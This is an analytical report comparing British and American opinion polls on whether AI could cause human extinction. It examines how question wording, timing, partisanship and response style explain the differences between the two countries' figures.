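Britons and Americans also gave similar answers when YouGov asked them to choose likely causes of extinction from a list. In a survey of 1,128 American adults on 14–16 August 2025, 16% chose robots or AI, compared with 17% in Britain in mid-2023. Nuclear war came first in both surveys with 55%, while climate change and pandemics were each a few points lower in America.

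However, these surveys were taken more than two years apart, and the British figure had risen by ten points in less than a year and a half before mid-2023. If it had fallen to 10% or risen to 25% by the time of the later survey, the match would be a coincidence.

YouGov's larger study, *English speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, reports that between 9% and 16% of respondents in each country surveyed, including Britain and the United States, chose robots or AI. The American survey of August 2025 seems to be part of this study, since it used the same questions and its results fall within the published ranges. If so, America was at the top of the range, and Britain was level with it or up to seven points lower.

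If Britain's result was no higher than 16%, the share of Britons choosing AI had not grown since mid-2023, despite two more years of rapid progress and heavy news coverage. It may have fallen, though a drop from 17% to 16% would be well within the margin of error. Fear of AI may still have grown, because AI's place in a ranking can stay the same while people become more afraid of every danger on the list.

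### An American series with no British equivalent

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI might bring the human race to an end. No pollster appears to have published the same question in Britain. After finding 46% concerned in April 2023, YouGov got these results:

| Date | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total concerned | Not at all concerned | Not sure |
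|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% | 23% | 11% |
| Nov–Dec 2024 | 1,110 | – | – | 36% | – | – |
| March 2025 | 1,132 | 14% | 23% | 37% | 22% | 15% |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% | 16% | 18% |

The figures come from YouGov's results for November 2023 and March 2025, YouGov's *AI* (2026) and, for late 2024, MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*.

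Concern fell after 2023 and then recovered, rising eight points between the last two surveys. YouGov gives a margin of error of about four points for each of those surveys after allowing for weighting, so the margin for the change is about 5.5 points and the rise is probably real. It came before the researchers' warnings of extinction made headlines in September 2026.

The total share who were concerned was about the same in spring 2026 as in November 2023, but the share who were not at all concerned fell by seven points and the share who weren't sure rose by seven. Excluding those who weren't sure, concern rose from about 48% to about 54%.

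The share of Americans who thought AI was already more intelligent than people, or was at least somewhat likely to become so, fell from 60% in March 2025 to 54% a year later, so concern did not rise because more people expected AI to outsmart humans. Perhaps those who expected highly capable AI had become more worried about what it would do. Others may have been thinking of dangers that don't require an AI smarter than humans, such as a weapon that people design with its help.

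In late 2024, 49% of Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of all adults, according to MarketingProfs. Ipsos had earlier found that Britons who claimed to know more about AI were more likely to take either side.

General worry about AI has not always moved with concern about extinction. ITIF's *Americans Divided on Whether AI Will Make Things Better or Worse* (2024) reports that in Public First's polls, the share of Americans who said they were worried about AI rose from 32% in 2023 to 37% in May 2024. The shares who felt anxious or scared also rose. Yet by the end of 2024, YouGov's figure for concern about extinction was lower than in any of its 2023 surveys. This is a reason not to infer growing fear of extinction from British surveys that show growing pessimism about AI.

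### What the American series suggests about the British 75%

In Britain, 75% told YouGov they were concerned about a "threat to humanity". If YouGov had asked about the end of the human race instead, the figure would have been about 43%, assuming the wording had the same effect as in America. There, 77% said they were concerned when asked with the vaguer wording in December 2025, and 45% did when asked about the end of the human race roughly four months later, a difference of 32 points.

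That is a rough guess. Opinion may have changed during those months, and the question on the human race came at the end of a long survey, after respondents had considered deepfakes, job losses and AI consciousness. It also had a "not sure" option, which 18% chose, while at most about 6% gave no opinion on the question about the threat to humanity. Even so, 43% is a more plausible figure for British concern about extinction than 75%.

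In the same survey from spring 2026, 80% of Americans asked about a decline of human oversight in decision-making were at least somewhat concerned, and 57% were very concerned. Only 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race. A decline of oversight could mean little more than companies letting software choose whom to hire, which is much milder than losing control of AI altogether.

### How mismatched polls exaggerate the gap

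Ipsos found that 19% of Britons thought extinction from AI likely. Two other American polls produced much higher figures. In May 2023, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation, and in October 2025, a Yahoo/YouGov poll found that 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. Taken at face value, these results suggest that Americans are about three times as likely as Britons to hold such fears.

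In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, Ipsos asked Americans whether AI *could* threaten civilisation. Four months later, it asked Britons whether extinction was *likely*. That is a much stronger claim, so the two results are hard to compare.

The Yahoo/YouGov question is closer to the British one because it also asked what was likely. But its result came two years later, and American concern about extinction has moved by eight points or more in less time. Some people may also take "destroy humanity" to mean something less than extinction. Ipsos' middle option probably lowered the British figure too.

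YouGov's matched survey found Americans slightly more concerned than Britons, but comparing the 75% of Britons who were concerned in December 2025 with the 45% of Americans who were concerned in spring 2026 would make Britons look far more concerned.

It is easy to make the same mistake with polls from September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Public First survey of 2,064 American adults, conducted for Politico on 13–15 September. In the survey, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%, which the coverage rounded up to about two-thirds.

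Landymore (2026) reported this result under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. That majority includes people who saw a "moderate" risk, who may not be terrified. Without them, the total is 37%. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

Even the answer "almost certain" is hard to interpret. In Public First's 2023 poll, only 7% of Americans put the chance of extinction above 1 in 2. Belief may have grown a great deal by 2026, but some of the 17% who answered "almost certain" may have meant that AI *could* destroy humanity, not that it would.

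The closest British question from that week was on 10 September, when YouGov asked whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect. It offered two answers about realism rather than several levels of risk, so it doesn't match the American question. Amodei's essay calling for slower progress also appeared before the Politico poll began but too late to influence the British answers. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warned of extinction believed what they were saying, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

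Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. That is very close to YouGov's results for both countries in December 2025, although Quinnipiac's phrase "human survival" is closer in meaning to extinction than YouGov's "humanity". The similarity may be accidental, because the pollsters, wording and dates differ. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, says in the release that Americans are much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

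### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023, American liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned about AI ending humanity, at 42% and 45%. By September 2026, YouGov found that concern had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. If liberals make up 30% of American adults, their 19-point rise alone would have added nearly six points to the national figure.

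The size of the partisan divide depends on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. The gap was smaller in the Politico poll, where 70% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Donald Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Landymore reports that the two groups were equally likely to choose "almost certain".

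On YouGov's list of causes, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose AI, by 18% to 12%. The poll was taken in August 2025, before the latest warnings, and the gap is small enough to be chance after allowing for weighting. It may also reflect the limit of three choices. Only 12% of Republicans chose climate change, compared with 56% of Democrats, which left many Republicans with more choices for other causes. British Conservatives had also been more likely to choose AI and less likely to choose climate change in 2022.

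The Express Tribune notes that President Trump has dismissed the warnings about extinction and treated AI as an economic priority. On unfamiliar subjects, people often follow politicians they like and oppose those they dislike, so his stance could have made liberals more concerned. It evidently did not reassure conservatives much, since their concern stayed level and most Trump voters still saw at least a moderate risk.

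British opinion on AI seems less partisan than American opinion. NatCen found that people on the right and left were equally supportive of regulating AI, and that digital skills and income may matter more than politics. However, supporting regulation is not the same as fearing extinction. On the question that came closest to asking about extinction, Rethink Priorities found in 2024 that voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, were the most likely to name AI as a cause.

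### Explaining the differences that remain

American liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned in 2023, so partisanship can't explain why Americans were more worried than Britons in March of that year. It might explain part of the ten-point difference between the two countries in the share who were very concerned in December 2025, if American liberals had already become more alarmed by then. YouGov's article doesn't break that result down by politics.

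Response style, a habit of answering in a certain way whatever the subject, is another possible explanation. Americans might say "very" more readily, or be quicker to tell a pollster that they are worried. Public First's polls are evidence against a general habit of claiming to be worried. Americans were more worried than Britons about AI, but less worried about climate change, nuclear war and a major international war, and equally worried about terrorism. Americans also did not tick boxes more freely. When Public First asked about the important risks from advanced AI, 44% of Americans chose unemployment and 34% chose military robots, each five points lower than in Britain.

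It is harder to rule out that Americans are more inclined than Britons to say "very" whatever the question. When YouGov has asked Americans about the end of the human race, about 40% of those concerned have usually given the stronger answer, close to the share of concerned Britons who did so when asked about the threat to humanity. That suggests Americans don't always choose the top of the scale, but the subjects differ, and Britons might have said "very" even less often if YouGov had asked them about the human race. Comparing how often people in each country said "very" on unrelated questions in the same survey would be one way to find out.

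Differences in method between the matched polls are probably a minor factor. Public First interviewed people online in both countries and weighted both samples by age, gender, region and social grade. By contrast, Pew Research Center interviewed people by phone in the UK but used a mostly online panel in Australia for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). People may admit to fewer strange-sounding fears when speaking to a stranger. Public First's British and American volunteers still came from separate panels, and one could contain more careless respondents than the other. But if careless respondents were agreeing with everything, they should have raised the American figures for other dangers too.

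Americans seem more inclined to expect the end of the world. In an older YouGov poll, 31% of Americans and 23% of Britons thought an apocalyptic disaster likely in their lifetime, according to Christian Today's *One in four Brits expect an apocalyptic disaster in their lifetime*. Religion is part of the reason, as 16% of Americans linked such a disaster to the Second Coming. On YouGov's list of causes, 12% of Americans chose a religious apocalypse in 2025, against 5% of Britons in YouGov's *Human extinction 2022* (2022). There is no sign that this makes Americans more afraid of AI. People who are sure of a religious apocalypse might even think AI less likely to end the world.

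Americans also expect powerful AI sooner. In 2023, 56% thought AI would reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, compared with 49% of Britons, and in 2024 the figures were 55% and 47%. This fits Public First's results quite well, since people who expect the technology earlier should also expect more of the danger to fall within a shorter period. Americans gave more pessimistic answers than Britons to the questions about worry and the breakdown of civilisation, which covered the next 50 years, but not to the question about extinction, which covered 100.

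This explanation has gaps. Someone who doubts that human-level AI will arrive by 2040 could easily expect it well before 2073. It also can't account for the stronger American answers in December 2025, because a threat that may come "eventually" has no deadline. But unlike the other explanations, it is based on a difference that Public First measured in the same two polls and found again a year later.
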